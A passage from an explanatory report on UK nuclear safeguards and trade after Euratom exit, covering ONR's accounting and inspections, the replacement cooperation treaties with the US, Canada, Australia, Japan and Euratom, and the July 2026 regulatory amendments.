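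ONR has reported the mismatch in at least three annual reports. In 2023 and 2024 it said the mismatch affected Capenhurst, while its 2025 report refers to "UK sites". The mismatch may have spread, or ONR may only have chosen a more general description. ONR says it is still helping the IAEA to understand the differences.

Changing the British rules might remove the cause. ONR wrote in 2024 that planned amendments would bring its requirements closer to global standards, and it responded to the government's consultation on them in October 2025. It has not said whether the amendments would fix this problem.

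### The new plutonium store at Sellafield

The IAEA also has to update its selection of facilities as the plutonium moves. Sellafield plans to take cans of plutonium out of their existing stores, repackage or treat the contents, and move the material to the Sellafield Product and Residue Store for long-term storage. The repackaging and treatment will take place in the Sellafield Retreatment Plant, which should start operating in 2028.

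If the IAEA kept inspecting only the old stores, its coverage would shrink as cans were moved out, even though the plutonium remained in civil use and the UK had withdrawn none of it. The energy department and the IAEA have therefore agreed that the agency will select the new store for safeguards when the retreatment plant starts. They intend to keep the current quantity of separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards throughout the move.

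Treatment could be the hardest stage to verify, because inspectors can no longer rely on counting sealed cans once workers open them. ONR has announced the plan for the store but has not said whether the IAEA will also select the retreatment plant. ONR is working with the IAEA, the site operator and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority on the arrangements.

### The overseas territories

The 2018 voluntary offer agreement covers facilities within the United Kingdom, so it does not settle what safeguards should apply in some British overseas territories. The UK has safeguards obligations for its territories covered by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. The 2018 agreement does not meet these obligations, and its allowance for military withdrawals from safeguards would be poorly suited to a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

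By 2024 the energy department was discussing with ONR how to meet the obligations. ONR said it was willing to help but had no legal power to provide safeguards assurances there. It would first need to assess the staff, money and legal changes the work would require. The discussions paused during 2025, and the department resumed them in November.

ONR does not attribute this gap to the exit from Euratom. None of the territories has a nuclear power station, so the quantities of any nuclear material there are probably small. ONR hopes the government will clarify its role during 2026.

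## Nuclear trade agreements with five partners

The UK's nuclear trade with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan had largely taken place under treaties that Euratom had signed. Those treaties stopped covering the UK when it left, so it needed its own arrangements with all four countries, and an agreement with Euratom itself. The IAEA agreement kept international inspectors in the UK, but it did not entitle an American company to sell a reactor pump to a British power station.

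### Why trade could have stopped

The UK can trade in civil nuclear goods with most countries without a cooperation agreement, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024). The UK may sign one where the other country's law or politics requires it, or where both sides see some other benefit.

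Under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies can export reactors, major reactor components and nuclear fuel only to a partner that has a cooperation agreement with the United States. The UK had no such "123 agreement". *Status of US-UK 123 Agreement Regarding Nuclear Trade* (2019), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that every Euratom member could rely on the US–Euratom agreement and a 1958 Act instead. Without a new treaty, these exports to the UK would have lost their legal basis.

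American approval required the president to send Congress the agreement with an assessment of the proliferation risks, and the director of national intelligence to submit a separate analysis of British export controls. In its message to Congress, the White House described two consecutive reviews, of 30 and 60 days of "continuous session". Long recesses do not count, so the reviews could take much longer than three months.

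Canada and Australia wanted treaties for a different reason. Neither has nuclear weapons, and both were selling uranium to the United Kingdom, which does. They wanted a binding promise that none of it would end up in a warhead.

### One shipment of Australian uranium

A supplier country usually keeps consent rights over what it sells, so the buyer needs its permission for certain later actions, most commonly to enrich uranium to 20% or more, reprocess spent fuel, or send the material to another country (a "retransfer"). Material that carries such conditions, including any plutonium made from it, is called obligated material.

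Suppose a British power company buys 10 tonnes of natural uranium from Australia. It sends the uranium to the Capenhurst enrichment plant, which processes it together with 30 tonnes that carry no supplier's conditions. Nobody can tell the atoms apart after mixing. The accounts therefore treat a quarter of everything that comes out as Australian. The UK–Australia treaty, published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), sets out this proportional rule. With invented but realistic figures, the result is:

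| Stage | Whole batch | Australian-obligated share |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium entering Capenhurst | 40 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Uranium enriched to 4% | 5 tonnes | 1.25 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium left over | 35 tonnes | 8.75 tonnes |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | About 50 kg | About 12.5 kg |

The company needs an import licence, and the government's guide advises allowing two months for the application. Once the uranium arrives, ONR confirms receipt to the Australian authorities. Capenhurst then enriches it to 4%, which doesn't require Australia's consent because it is far below the 20% limit. The Springfields factory near Preston makes it into fuel, and a power station uses the fuel for several years. At each stage the operator reports the Australian share to ONR under the code S, and the UK sends Australia an annual report.

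The spent fuel then goes into storage with the 12.5 kg of Australian-obligated plutonium still inside it. Australia must consent in writing before anyone reprocesses that fuel or sends it abroad. It gives some consents in advance through a list of approved countries and processes. The conditions end only when the material leaves the UK with consent, when it becomes unusable or practically irrecoverable, or when the two governments agree to lift them.

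Australian uranium enriched at an American plant carries the code T, and both Australia and the United States have rights over it. Some material is also subject to conditions from treaties that the UK never replaced. The UK has no cooperation agreement with Ukraine, for example, but it must still honour the Euratom–Ukraine agreement for any items that were in the UK when the transition period ended.

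Companies can sometimes avoid shipping uranium by swapping the conditions attached to two batches. A company with an Australian-obligated batch in the UK and an equivalent batch with no conditions abroad can ask the authorities to exchange the batches' codes, so that Australia's conditions apply to the batch abroad instead. ONR and the energy department decide each case and consult the supplier country where necessary. The batches must be of equivalent quality, so a company cannot use an exchange to move Australia's conditions from valuable material to waste.

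These conditions also limit the UK's freedom under its IAEA agreement to withdraw civil material from safeguards for national security reasons. The Australian treaty prohibits any military use of obligated material, including in submarine reactors and depleted uranium munitions. Withdrawing obligated material for such a use could therefore breach the treaty even if the UK had notified the IAEA.

### The United States, Canada and Australia

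The UK signed all three treaties with its main suppliers in 2018. The American text is another Foreign and Commonwealth Office *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2018), and the Canadian one is the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2023). The US Department of State's *Nuclear energy* (2020) gives the date the American treaty took effect.

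| | United States | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed** | 4 May 2018 | 2 November 2018 | 21 August 2018 |
| **Took effect** | 31 December 2020 | 31 December 2020 | Under its terms, no earlier than 31 December 2020 |
| **Earlier treaties** | US–Euratom, 1996 | Canada–Euratom, 1959 | Australia–Euratom, 2011; UK–Australia, 1979 |
| **Enrichment** | Permitted up to 20%; agreed conditions above that | Consent needed for 20% or more | Consent needed for 20% or more |
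| **Reprocessing** | Permitted in advance at listed plants | Permitted as part of an energy programme that both sides have considered | Consent needed |
| **Retransfer** | Consent needed, given in advance for many items to listed countries | Consent needed, given in advance for lower-risk materials to agreed countries | Consent needed, with a list of approved countries |
| **Disputes that talks do not settle** | Mediation or arbitration, only if both sides agree | Binding arbitration if either side asks | Arbitration if either side asks |
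| **Duration** | 30 years, but either side can leave on one year's notice | 30 years, then renewals of 10 years | 30 years, then until one side gives 12 months' notice |

The American treaty has the most detailed controls. The UK can store separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium covered by the treaty only at places on a list it gives the US. It can reprocess American-obligated fuel only at Sellafield, for which the treaty's annex lists a licensed capacity of 2,550 tonnes a year. This permission has had little practical value since Sellafield stopped reprocessing in 2022.

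Another clause may affect plutonium disposal. The UK can change the physical or chemical form of American-obligated plutonium only at plants listed in an annex, and it listed none for such work. If the plutonium that Sellafield plans to treat or immobilise includes American-obligated material, the UK may have to list the new plants first. This should be easy. The UK notifies the US and describes the plant and its safeguards, and the US has 30 days to send an acknowledgement, which confirms only that it received the notice.

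However, the US can suspend its permission if it has objective evidence of a serious threat to either country's security or of a significant increase in the risk of proliferation. It must first hold talks at cabinet level. It cannot remove countries from the approved retransfer list to gain a commercial advantage.

If the UK's safeguards agreement with the IAEA stops operating, the treaty also allows American staff to examine plant designs, demand records, inspect British sites and install their own monitoring devices, unless both governments agree that a substitute arrangement with the IAEA is adequate. Before 2021, Euratom's inspectors would have kept working if the IAEA's had left, but now the fallback for American-obligated material could be inspection by the US alone.

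If the UK ended its IAEA agreement without an acceptable replacement, the US could stop cooperating and demand the return of what it had supplied, paying fair market value for it. Canada and Australia can also demand the return of their material if the UK repudiates IAEA safeguards. These terms give the UK a strong reason not to use its right to leave the IAEA agreement on six months' notice.

The American treaty will expire at the end of 2050 unless the two governments extend it, and they must begin discussing an extension at least two years earlier. A nuclear power station that opens in the 2030s could easily still be running in 2050. If the treaty lapsed, American companies would lose their legal basis for major exports, but the UK would remain bound by the conditions on everything they had already delivered. The Canadian and Australian treaties continue after 30 years unless a party ends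 them.

Canada's treaty covers the widest range of goods, including tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the equipment for handling it. It also applies automatically to low-enriched uranium and some other materials that reach the UK through a third country, if that country identifies them as subject to a Canadian agreement.

As well as consent, Australia's treaty requires the two governments to consult on any new enrichment or reprocessing project that would affect Australian-obligated material while the project is still being planned.

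### How the terms differ from Euratom's

The UK government's stated aim was continuity. Its 2019 guidance page, *Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, describes the American, Canadian and Australian treaties as "replicating the effect" of Euratom's agreements in a bilateral setting. Replacing Euratom with the UK as a party still changed how the conditions worked.

The most important change is that the new treaties treat the UK as a separate recipient. Euratom's treaties treated the whole Community, including British and French plants, as one recipient. Sending fuel that contains American-obligated uranium from Springfields to France is now a retransfer that requires American consent, although lists of approved countries can make that consent routine.

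Britain's energy department and ONR also took over responsibility for the conditions. They now exchange notices with the suppliers, keep the inventories and decide how to account for mixed material.

### Japan and the older British treaty

The UK already had its own 1998 treaty with Japan, alongside a 2007 Euratom–Japan agreement. Parallel Parliament's *Draft Nuclear Safeguards (Fissionable Material and Relevant International Agreements) (EU Exit)* (2021) records that the energy minister, Anne-Marie Trevelyan, told MPs in April 2021 that the UK had no such treaty with the US, Canada or Australia. She was wrong about Australia, since the new Australian treaty expressly ends a bilateral one from 1979. The UK could perhaps have amended that treaty, as it did with Japan's, but chose to write a new one.

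The Japanese treaty could not continue unchanged because it required nuclear material from Japan to be under Euratom safeguards while in the UK, a condition the UK could no longer meet after Euratom's inspectors left. The two governments first exchanged diplomatic notes, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, under which Japan would accept the new IAEA agreement and the British domestic regime instead. The notes took effect with the IAEA agreement and were to last until a permanent amendment replaced them.

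The two governments signed that amendment in London on 16 December 2020, two weeks before the handover. Japan's parliament approved it on 4 June 2021, and it took effect on 1 September (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2021). Without the notes, trade with Japan would have depended for eight months on a treaty that the UK could not fulfil.

Besides removing Euratom, the amendment extended the 1998 treaty to technology, including designs, manuals and training, and to equipment that both sides agree was made with that technology, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2023). It also gave each country the right to end cooperation and demand its goods back if the other set off a nuclear explosion. Any explosion by Japan would trigger this right, but one by the UK would do so only if it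 had used something covered by the treaty. The difference reflects the UK's status as a nuclear-weapon state.

In November 2018 the business department announced that the UK had concluded all the replacement agreements it needed for uninterrupted nuclear trade (World Nuclear News, *UK, Canada sign Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2018). The claim was reasonable if "needed" meant that trade would otherwise have become unlawful. But the UK did not yet have an agreement with Euratom, whose members included its closest nuclear trading partners.

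### The agreement with Euratom

The UK did not need a nuclear trade agreement with Euratom while it was a member. The government's guide for companies dates the new agreement 24 December 2020, the day the two sides announced the wider trade deal. The nuclear agreement is a separate treaty, as World Nuclear News' *UK and Euratom sign Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* noted, so ending the trade deal would not automatically end it.

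The *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (Council of the European Union, 2021) covers trade in nuclear material, equipment and technology, and allows for cooperation on waste, safety, research and medical isotopes. Everything supplied under it must be used only for peaceful purposes.

Before a shipment comes under the treaty, the supplier side notifies the other in writing, and the recipient side confirms that it will hold the goods under the treaty and that the buyer has authorisation. If the two sides decide not to place a British export under the treaty, the British government may ask the receiving government for a separate assurance. Individual EU countries can also choose to leave technology outside the treaty.

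#### Safeguards and consent

Material in the EU must remain under both Euratom and IAEA safeguards, and material in the UK under both domestic and IAEA safeguards. If either side's IAEA agreement lapses, that side must promptly sign another of equivalent effectiveness and coverage, or apply an equivalent system itself. Article 9 makes continued cooperation depend on both sides' safeguards working to their mutual satisfaction. The EU can therefore respond commercially if ONR's inspections become inadequate, although its own inspectors can no longer discover this themselves.

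Enrichment to 20% or more requires the other side's written consent. The two sides have consented in advance to reprocessing, but only within a fuel programme agreed through consultation. The programme also governs where the recovered plutonium is stored and how it is used.

The rules on retransfers to a third country are looser for nuclear material, such as uranium and plutonium, than for equipment and technology. Equipment and technology need the supplier's consent unless the third country is on an approved list. Nuclear material needs consent only where the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group require it. The group consists of exporting countries, including the UK and all EU members, that follow common export rules.

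The agreement also bars both sides from reducing nuclear safety protection below the standards they shared at the end of 2020, unless binding international standards conflict with those shared standards. Within that limit, the UK can set its own rules.

#### Disputes, duration and surviving rights

Disputes go first to a joint committee. If the committee cannot settle a dispute, either side can take it to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Each side appoints one arbitrator, and those two choose a chair from another country. The Court of Justice has no role, so the arrangement May's successor obtained respected her objection to the Court. It resembles the tribunal that Sir William Cash proposed in 2017, though the arbitrators need not be judges.

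The agreement lasts for 30 years and then renews itself for 10 years at a time. Either side can end it at the close of a period by giving at least six months' notice. During a period, one side can suspend or terminate cooperation only after a serious breach by the other, and must first try to resolve the problem in the joint committee. The agreement commits the UK for longer than Euratom membership did, because the UK could leave Euratom on two years' notice.

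If cooperation ends because of a serious breach, the supplier can require the return of its goods. Even after the agreement ends, the rules on peaceful use, safeguards, physical protection, retransfers, enrichment and reprocessing apply for as long as the other side holds goods covered by it. Dutch uranium delivered in 2025 would still be subject to these rules in 2060 if it was in a British store, even if the agreement had expired. The promises on safety standards and research cooperation would end with the agreement.

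### Fuel supply outside the Supply Agency

The UK also left Euratom's common supply system. Buyers and sellers in the Community normally negotiate the price and quantity themselves, but the Supply Agency must sign their contract. Since 2021, British power companies have been able to sign contracts with uranium mining or enrichment companies without the Agency's signature.

Contracting directly saves buyers a step, which is a modest gain in a normal market. The agency's powers would matter more in a shortage. The Euratom Treaty entitles all users in the Community to equal access to supplies, and if the agency cannot meet every order for a particular offer, it must share the available material among buyers in proportion to their orders. British companies no longer have this claim. That may not matter to a company with good long-term contracts, but one that had to buy quickly could end up behind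 larger competitors.

#### Capenhurst

Capenhurst's owner, Urenco, also enriches uranium in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Separate treaties govern its technology. The main ones are the Treaty of Almelo, signed in 1970 by the UK, West Germany and the Netherlands, and the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 by those three countries and France. The new agreement with Euratom expressly leaves both unaffected, and the UK–US agreement reaffirms the treaties that cover the American plant. Urenco therefore did not need a new legal basis for its business when the UK left Euratom.

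Urenco's Capenhurst plant is now an outside supplier when it sells enriched uranium to a French or Swedish power company, and the Euratom Supply Agency concludes the contract on the European side. The UK–Euratom agreement commits both sides to facilitating trade under fair commercial conditions, but Article 9 bars either side from using the agreement to frustrate Euratom's common supply policy. If the agency favoured plants inside the EU, Urenco could have difficulty using the agreement to object.

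This risk is smaller than it sounds because enrichment customers often own the uranium and pay the plant only to enrich it. The Euratom Treaty regulates such processing contracts less strictly than sales, though companies must notify the agency of them. Urenco can also supply some EU customers from its German and Dutch plants.

#### Springfields

Springfields turns enriched uranium into fuel for power stations, which the new treaties allow without separate consent. The US treaty specifically permits it, and the UK did not have to name Springfields in the annex because the uranium is enriched to less than 20%. The factory must still keep separate accounts for uranium with different suppliers' conditions, as British operators did under Euratom.

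The Euratom Treaty prohibits customs duties and quantitative restrictions on nuclear goods traded between members. While the UK belonged to Euratom, enriched uranium delivered from the Netherlands to Springfields moved within this common market. Such a delivery is now an import that needs a licence, and the authorities on both sides may exchange notices to bring it under the new agreement.

Nuclear fuel leaving the UK needs an export licence, and the exporter normally has to give the government details of the shipment at least 30 days ahead. These include the end user, the isotopes, the chemical form, the route and the planned dates at each port. If some details are not yet known, the exporter gives estimates and corrects them later. A factory with regular customers can plan for these steps, but an urgent replacement order will be harder to deliver.

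Sending technology, such as an emailed design, can also count as a nuclear export. A company must notify the government of the first transfer under a licence and keep a record of later ones. For work with EU countries, the energy department asks companies to estimate the number of transfers, in bands from fewer than 100 to more than 100,000.

### What the UK gained and lost

The UK's main gain was the power to sign and change its own agreements with the largest suppliers. It had already made some agreements of its own while in Euratom, and seven of its eleven cooperation agreements date from before the 2016 referendum: those with China, South Korea, Russia, Japan, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and India. As a member, however, it had to submit draft agreements on matters covered by the Euratom Treaty to the European Commission, which could object. It no longer needs that clearance, and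 it can seek new terms from the United States or Canada without first agreeing a position with more than two dozen other countries.

The UK has had little visible use for this freedom so far. In September 2025 it and the US announced a partnership to speed up reactor approvals. HSF Kramer's *UK-US nuclear deal* (2025), a law firm's analysis, reports that the two countries' regulators will share out parts of each review and recognise each other's assessments, while still making their own decisions. They aim to approve a reactor design in two years and license a site in one. The partnership does not replace the 2018 treaty's rules on consent. It is also not evidence of a benefit from leaving Euratom, because Euratom's members license their own reactors and could cooperate with American regulators in the same way.

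In the following months, official changes applied to British rules, not the treaties' terms. In June 2026 the House of Lords considered amendments to the domestic safeguards regulations, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026). Ministers can use such regulations to change what a British operator must report, but not to release the UK from a treaty commitment to a supplier.

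The UK gained the ability to sign its own agreements but lost the bargaining strength of a larger group. A supplier in a dispute with the UK risks only its British sales, while one in a dispute with Euratom risks sales across the whole Community, including France, which has far more reactors than the UK. The UK still obtained workable terms in 2018, including advance American consent to reprocessing, though its partners also wanted existing trade to continue and had Euratom's agreements to copy. The UK's weaker position is more likely to matter when a supplier wants to change those terms or when the American treaty comes up for renewal.

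The loss of free movement had a more immediate effect. The new agreements kept trade with the main suppliers lawful, and British companies can still trade with the EU, but they now need licences and must give advance notice. Where a supplier's conditions apply, they may also need the supplier's consent to send fuel to countries that once shared a market with the UK.

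## The domestic regime since 2021

The UK's trading partners and the IAEA depend on the nuclear accounts that ONR has collected and checked since the exit. According to ONR, the larger sites in 2022 were ten reactor sites, two reprocessing and waste management sites, an enrichment site, a fuel factory and several sites being decommissioned. These sites now contain 67 material balance areas. ONR also regulates more than 130 small holders of nuclear material, mostly universities, research centres and small businesses.

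### Reports and inspections

ONR examines every accounting report that operators submit, asks the operators to correct any errors, and converts the figures into the IAEA's format. In 2025 it sent the IAEA more than 1,000 reports containing about 500,000 lines of data, up from about 300,000 lines the year before. ONR did not explain the increase.

The software for this work is called the Safeguards Information Management and Reporting System. The French authorities who reviewed the British regime in 2022 recommended that ONR obtain wider rights to the software's source code, and ONR reached an agreement in principle with the developer the following year. Wider rights should make ONR less dependent on one supplier.

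On site, inspectors compare an operator's reports with its records and check whether the plant matches its declared design. They also examine how the operator takes its annual inventory, whether staff follow the control plan, and how well systems such as measuring equipment and tracking software work.

ONR rates each inspection. An amber rating means it has asked the operator to close a gap in compliance. In 2022 and 2023, a green rating meant broad compliance with few or no minor shortfalls. Since 2024, ONR has defined green only as a result that led to no formal action, so recent green ratings are less informative than earlier ones.

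| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **On-site inspections** | 39 | 32 | 26 | 20 |
| **Rated green** | 35 | 29 | 25 | 18 |
| **Rated amber** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Still in progress** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Formal assessments of documents** | 6 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| **Control plans assessed** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Control plans rated amber** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Eight of the 117 inspections over these four years, or 7%, ended in an amber rating. ONR also assessed eight control plans and rated four of them amber. ONR chooses its work partly according to risk, so neither proportion is a reliable estimate for the whole industry. In the first two years, the gaps inspectors found generally concerned procedures, the reliability of safeguards systems, and the capability and capacity of staff. ONR's annual reports do not name the operators but record that each had corrected its shortcomings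 or was doing so.

### What the falling number of inspections means

The number of on-site inspections almost halved between 2022 and 2025, while the number of material balance areas fell only from 69 to 67. ONR's annual reports do not explain the decline in inspections.

Several harmless explanations are possible. A new regulator has good reason to visit more often in its first years, before it knows how each site keeps its accounts. One inspection can also cover several facilities, and ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*, revised in 2026, allows inspectors to do some work remotely.

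The figures offer little evidence that ONR replaced visits with more work on documents. Formal assessments rose from six in 2022 to 11 in 2025, but six of those 11 concerned small holders and only five concerned larger facilities. ONR's safeguards staff also have other duties, such as advising the government on safeguards for Australia's planned nuclear-powered submarines. ONR has not said whether this work leaves less time for inspections.

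The decline meant that inspectors had fewer opportunities to compare the accounts with the material itself. Checking documents would not catch someone who removed plutonium and falsified all the records consistently. But the count alone cannot show how much protection the UK has lost, because ONR does not publish how long its inspections lasted or how many material balance areas they covered.

Cameras and seals could make up for some of the missing visits. Euratom relied on them at large plants, and the UK took over Euratom's equipment. However, according to its inspection guide, ONR does not expect to use safeguards equipment of its own routinely. The IAEA has equipment at some of the facilities it has selected, but large plants it has not selected may now have less independent monitoring between visits than under Euratom.

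### The 2023 review

NSR19 required the government to publish a review of the new regime before 1 January 2024. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) published its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* in 2023. The department chose a "light touch" approach because the regulations had been in operation for less than three years.

Officials held a workshop for the industry, met ONR and some operators separately, and sent a short questionnaire to ONR and the main operators. They also used the IAEA's and ONR's annual reports and attended a meeting where the two bodies reviewed UK safeguards. The department published no comparison of ONR's inspections with Euratom's.

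The review assessed the regulations against four objectives. For the first, meeting the UK's international obligations, DESNZ relied on the IAEA's continued ability to reach conclusions about British material. For the other three, it cited answers to the questionnaire:

| Objective | Published answers |
|---|---|
| Coverage and effectiveness equivalent to Euratom's | 55% "moderately successful", 33% "very successful" |
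| Keeping the confidence of the public, industry and trading partners | 66% "very successful" |
| Following best practice in British regulation | 44% "very successful", 33% "slightly successful" |

DESNZ did not say how many organisations answered, but there were probably nine, because every published percentage is a whole number of ninths, rounded down. If so, five respondents thought the regime had been moderately successful in matching Euratom, three thought it very successful, and one gave some other answer.

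These respondents all had an interest in the result, because they were either regulated companies or the regulator itself. The operators had worked with both inspectorates and could compare what each required. They were less able to judge whether ONR would detect a diversion of nuclear material, and few companies would ask for more inspection. DESNZ also asked about the confidence of the public and foreign trading partners, but did not send the questionnaire to either group.

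DESNZ concluded that the regulations had been "broadly successful" in meeting all four objectives. ONR largely agreed, but reported that the industry needed to improve the maintenance and resilience of its safeguards systems and its long-term supply of staff. ONR wanted further changes to NSR19 so that it could press for those improvements.

### Claims that the UK had matched Euratom

When Parliament debated amendments to NSR19 in June 2026, the opposition spokesman in the Commons committee overstated the review's cautious conclusion, saying it had found the new safeguards "successful in equalling the level" that Britain had had in Euratom. The energy minister Katie White said only that the regulations "were designed to be equivalent in effectiveness", according to Westminster Brief's transcript. The minister in the Lords also described equivalence as the aim of the design.

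The spokesman's claim had some basis, because DESNZ thought the regulations had broadly met four objectives, including equivalence. But he left out the word "broadly", and the most common answer on this objective had been "moderately successful". The review was also out of date as a guide to inspection. ONR carried out 39 inspections in 2022, the last full year before the review, nearly twice as many as in 2025.

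The evidence indicates that the UK has kept detailed accounts of its civil nuclear material and met its reporting obligations to the IAEA. However, nobody has published evidence that ONR's inspections are as likely as Euratom's to detect missing material.

### Operators' complaints about control plans

Most of the operators' criticism concerned the accountancy and control plan, the main requirement that NSR19 added to Euratom's rules. They told DESNZ that the plans took a great deal of staff time to write and maintain. They also questioned how much importance ONR attached to the plans and how much detail it wanted, and some thought the requirement had grown since the government first described it.

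The complaints also explain most of the "slightly successful" answers about best practice. Some respondents thought ONR had handled the plans neither proportionately nor consistently. Operators gain little from the freedom of an outcome-based rule if they cannot tell what the inspector will accept.

ONR had already acknowledged part of the problem during a separate government review in 2022, when it said newer inspectors sometimes treated its guidance as "akin to a checklist" instead of applying its principles to each site. This was foreseeable in a regulator that had to train inspectors quickly, but using guidance this way can turn an outcome-based rule back into a prescriptive one.

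DESNZ replied that operators and inspectors needed time to get used to the new approach, and that ONR was working on proportionality and consistency. DESNZ proposed to clarify the rules on control plans. It treated the staff time they required as outside the review's scope, but promised to look for other ways to address it.

The review had recommended deleting NSR19's list of the components of an accounting system to give operators more flexibility, but the government later changed its mind. Its *Proposed changes to the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2025), a consultation that ran from August to October, proposed keeping the list and adding to it, including the necessary equipment and resources and an "adequate number" of suitably qualified staff.

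Operators objected that they could not tell what number would be adequate. The UK government's consultation response, *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), left the decision to each operator, as the safety and security rules already do. This fits an outcome-based approach but does not settle the earlier complaint that operators could not predict ONR's judgement. The government did accept operators' objection to including security in the list, because other ONR inspectors already cover it.

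### The amendments of July 2026

The consultation drew 13 responses, eight of them from site operators. Respondents broadly supported the proposals but objected to several deadlines, which the government relaxed. ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* confirms that the amendments took effect in July 2026.

| Subject | Previous rule | Rule since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
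| **Design information** | Euratom's questionnaires | IAEA questionnaires, after a three-year transition |
| **Reporting a design change to ONR** | Within 30 days | Within 23 days |
| **Notice of an export** | At least 7 days before packing | At least 13 days before packing |
| **Notice of an import** | At least 4 days before unpacking | At least 7 days before unpacking |
| **Keeping records** | 5 years | 30 years |
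| **Breaking a particular safeguard provision** | Not an offence | An offence |
| **Unexpected gain of material** | Special report under NSR19 | Report through ONR's general incident process |

#### Design questionnaires

The UK had continued to use Euratom's questionnaires under a temporary arrangement with the IAEA. The IAEA's forms cover similar information but organise it differently and include new questions, including a section on what happens after a plant stops operating.

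The government first proposed a two-year transition. Operators wanted longer because they would have to retrain staff, revise their procedures and gather information from outside their safeguards teams. Under the three-year transition, existing facilities keep using the old forms for design changes in the first year and must use the new ones in the next two. At the end of the third year, any facility that has not submitted a new form in the previous 24 months must do so. ONR says both kinds of document will remain in use until July 2029.

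During the Lords debate, Earl Russell, a supporter of the amendments, asked how ONR would prevent errors while records existed in two formats. The minister replied that ONR would work closely with operators. The risk is smaller than Russell implied, because the new questionnaires describe facilities and do not replace the monthly and annual accounts. An error could still matter if it misled inspectors about where a plant stores or measures its material.

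Operators also have a new duty to report a change in a facility's type, such as the conversion of a fuel factory into a store. They must send preliminary details as soon as they decide on the change, followed by two fuller declarations. Breaking this rule is an offence. The original proposal would also have covered changes in a plant's capacity, but ONR (2025) warned that the wider definition could burden operators unnecessarily, and the government narrowed it.

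#### Deadlines

Operators used to have 30 days to report a design change to ONR, but the UK had to report it to the IAEA within the same 30 days. A company that altered a plant on 31 March could tell ONR on 29 April, leaving ONR one day to check the information and send it on. The company must now report by 22 April.

The government had wanted to give operators 15 days. Operators objected that drafting and internal approval would take longer, so the government settled on 23 days for operators and seven for ONR. According to Westminster Brief, the minister told the Lords that the seven days would give ONR five working days. The 23-day limit also applies to updated control plans and to design changes by small holders.

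The old export rule had a more serious flaw. The UK must tell the IAEA about an export at least ten days before the material leaves its last British facility, but operators had to tell ONR only seven days before packing it. A company that packed and dispatched a consignment on 20 May could lawfully notify ONR on 13 May, three days after the UK's deadline for telling the IAEA. Under the new rule, the company would have to notify ONR by 7 May.

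The UK must notify the IAEA of an import at least two days before anyone unpacks the material. The old four-day rule gave ONR only two days, including any weekend, to check an operator's notice, while the new rule gives it five.

The government first proposed 15 days for exports and nine for imports, then shortened both periods after operators objected. Operators still have to plan shipments earlier than before. When an MP asked whether operators had agreed to the revised deadlines, Katie White said the government had listened to their feedback and was still consulting them.

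#### Records

Operators must now keep their accounting and operating records for 30 years. The government argued that this would cause little disruption because nuclear site licences already require operators to keep records for that long. Keeping records for longer could also help investigators trace old discrepancies.

The argument is weaker for small holders, which generally do not have site licences. A university that could previously discard a record after five years must now keep it for 30. One respondent pointed out this problem, but the UK government answered mainly by discussing records of waste. Earl Russell also asked how organisations would keep computer records secure and readable for so long, and the minister's reply did not address this. No one has to recover records they had already destroyed before the change.

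#### The missing offence

NSR19 required operators to follow any particular safeguard provisions that ONR wrote for their sites, but the drafters left this duty out of the list of offences. Earl Russell asked why the gap had lasted seven years, and the minister answered that closing it required new regulations, which did not explain the delay.

The gap probably did little harm at first, because ONR had not imposed any of these rules by the 2023 review. The rules are likely to matter more now, because ONR's 2026 guide instructs inspectors to make sure that one is in force wherever the IAEA has agreed a "facility attachment", which sets out how safeguards apply at a particular plant. The amendments also allow ONR to change or withdraw such a rule.

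Some operators feared that ONR could impose rules they had no practical way to follow. The government assured them that ONR would always discuss a proposed rule with the operator, although the consultation draft of *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* required such discussion only "where necessary". The government also said that prosecution would remain a last resort, after other forms of enforcement.

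### Problems that the amendments left unsolved

Small holders under the lighter regime do not have to give ONR advance notice of imports and exports. If a university sends uranium abroad without telling ONR promptly, the receiving country may report its arrival before the UK reports its departure. The IAEA must then investigate the unmatched shipment.

ONR had seen such cases and asked the government to end the exemption. In the meantime, it had written to all small holders requiring them to report their imports and exports. Under its 2026 inspection guide, they have 14 days after a transfer to report it, so they still do not have to report in advance.

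ONR also identified a cause of false discrepancies. British operators use a special code to correct the recorded quantity of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. The IAEA's format has no direct equivalent, so ONR's system omits the correction during conversion unless the operator also reports a change in the category of uranium. Without the correction, the IAEA's balance can show material as unaccounted for even though nothing is missing.

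This problem could help explain the differences between records and reports at Capenhurst, but ONR did not make that connection. ONR asked the government to amend the definition of the code. The government accepted two other corrections from ONR and deferred its remaining suggestions to the next review, due in 2028.

### The end of the separate safeguards report

Most of the public information about ONR's safeguards work comes from its annual safeguards reports. Regulation 41 of NSR19 required ONR to report to the Secretary of State each year on how it had applied the regulations. ONR also published the reports, although the regulation did not require it to.

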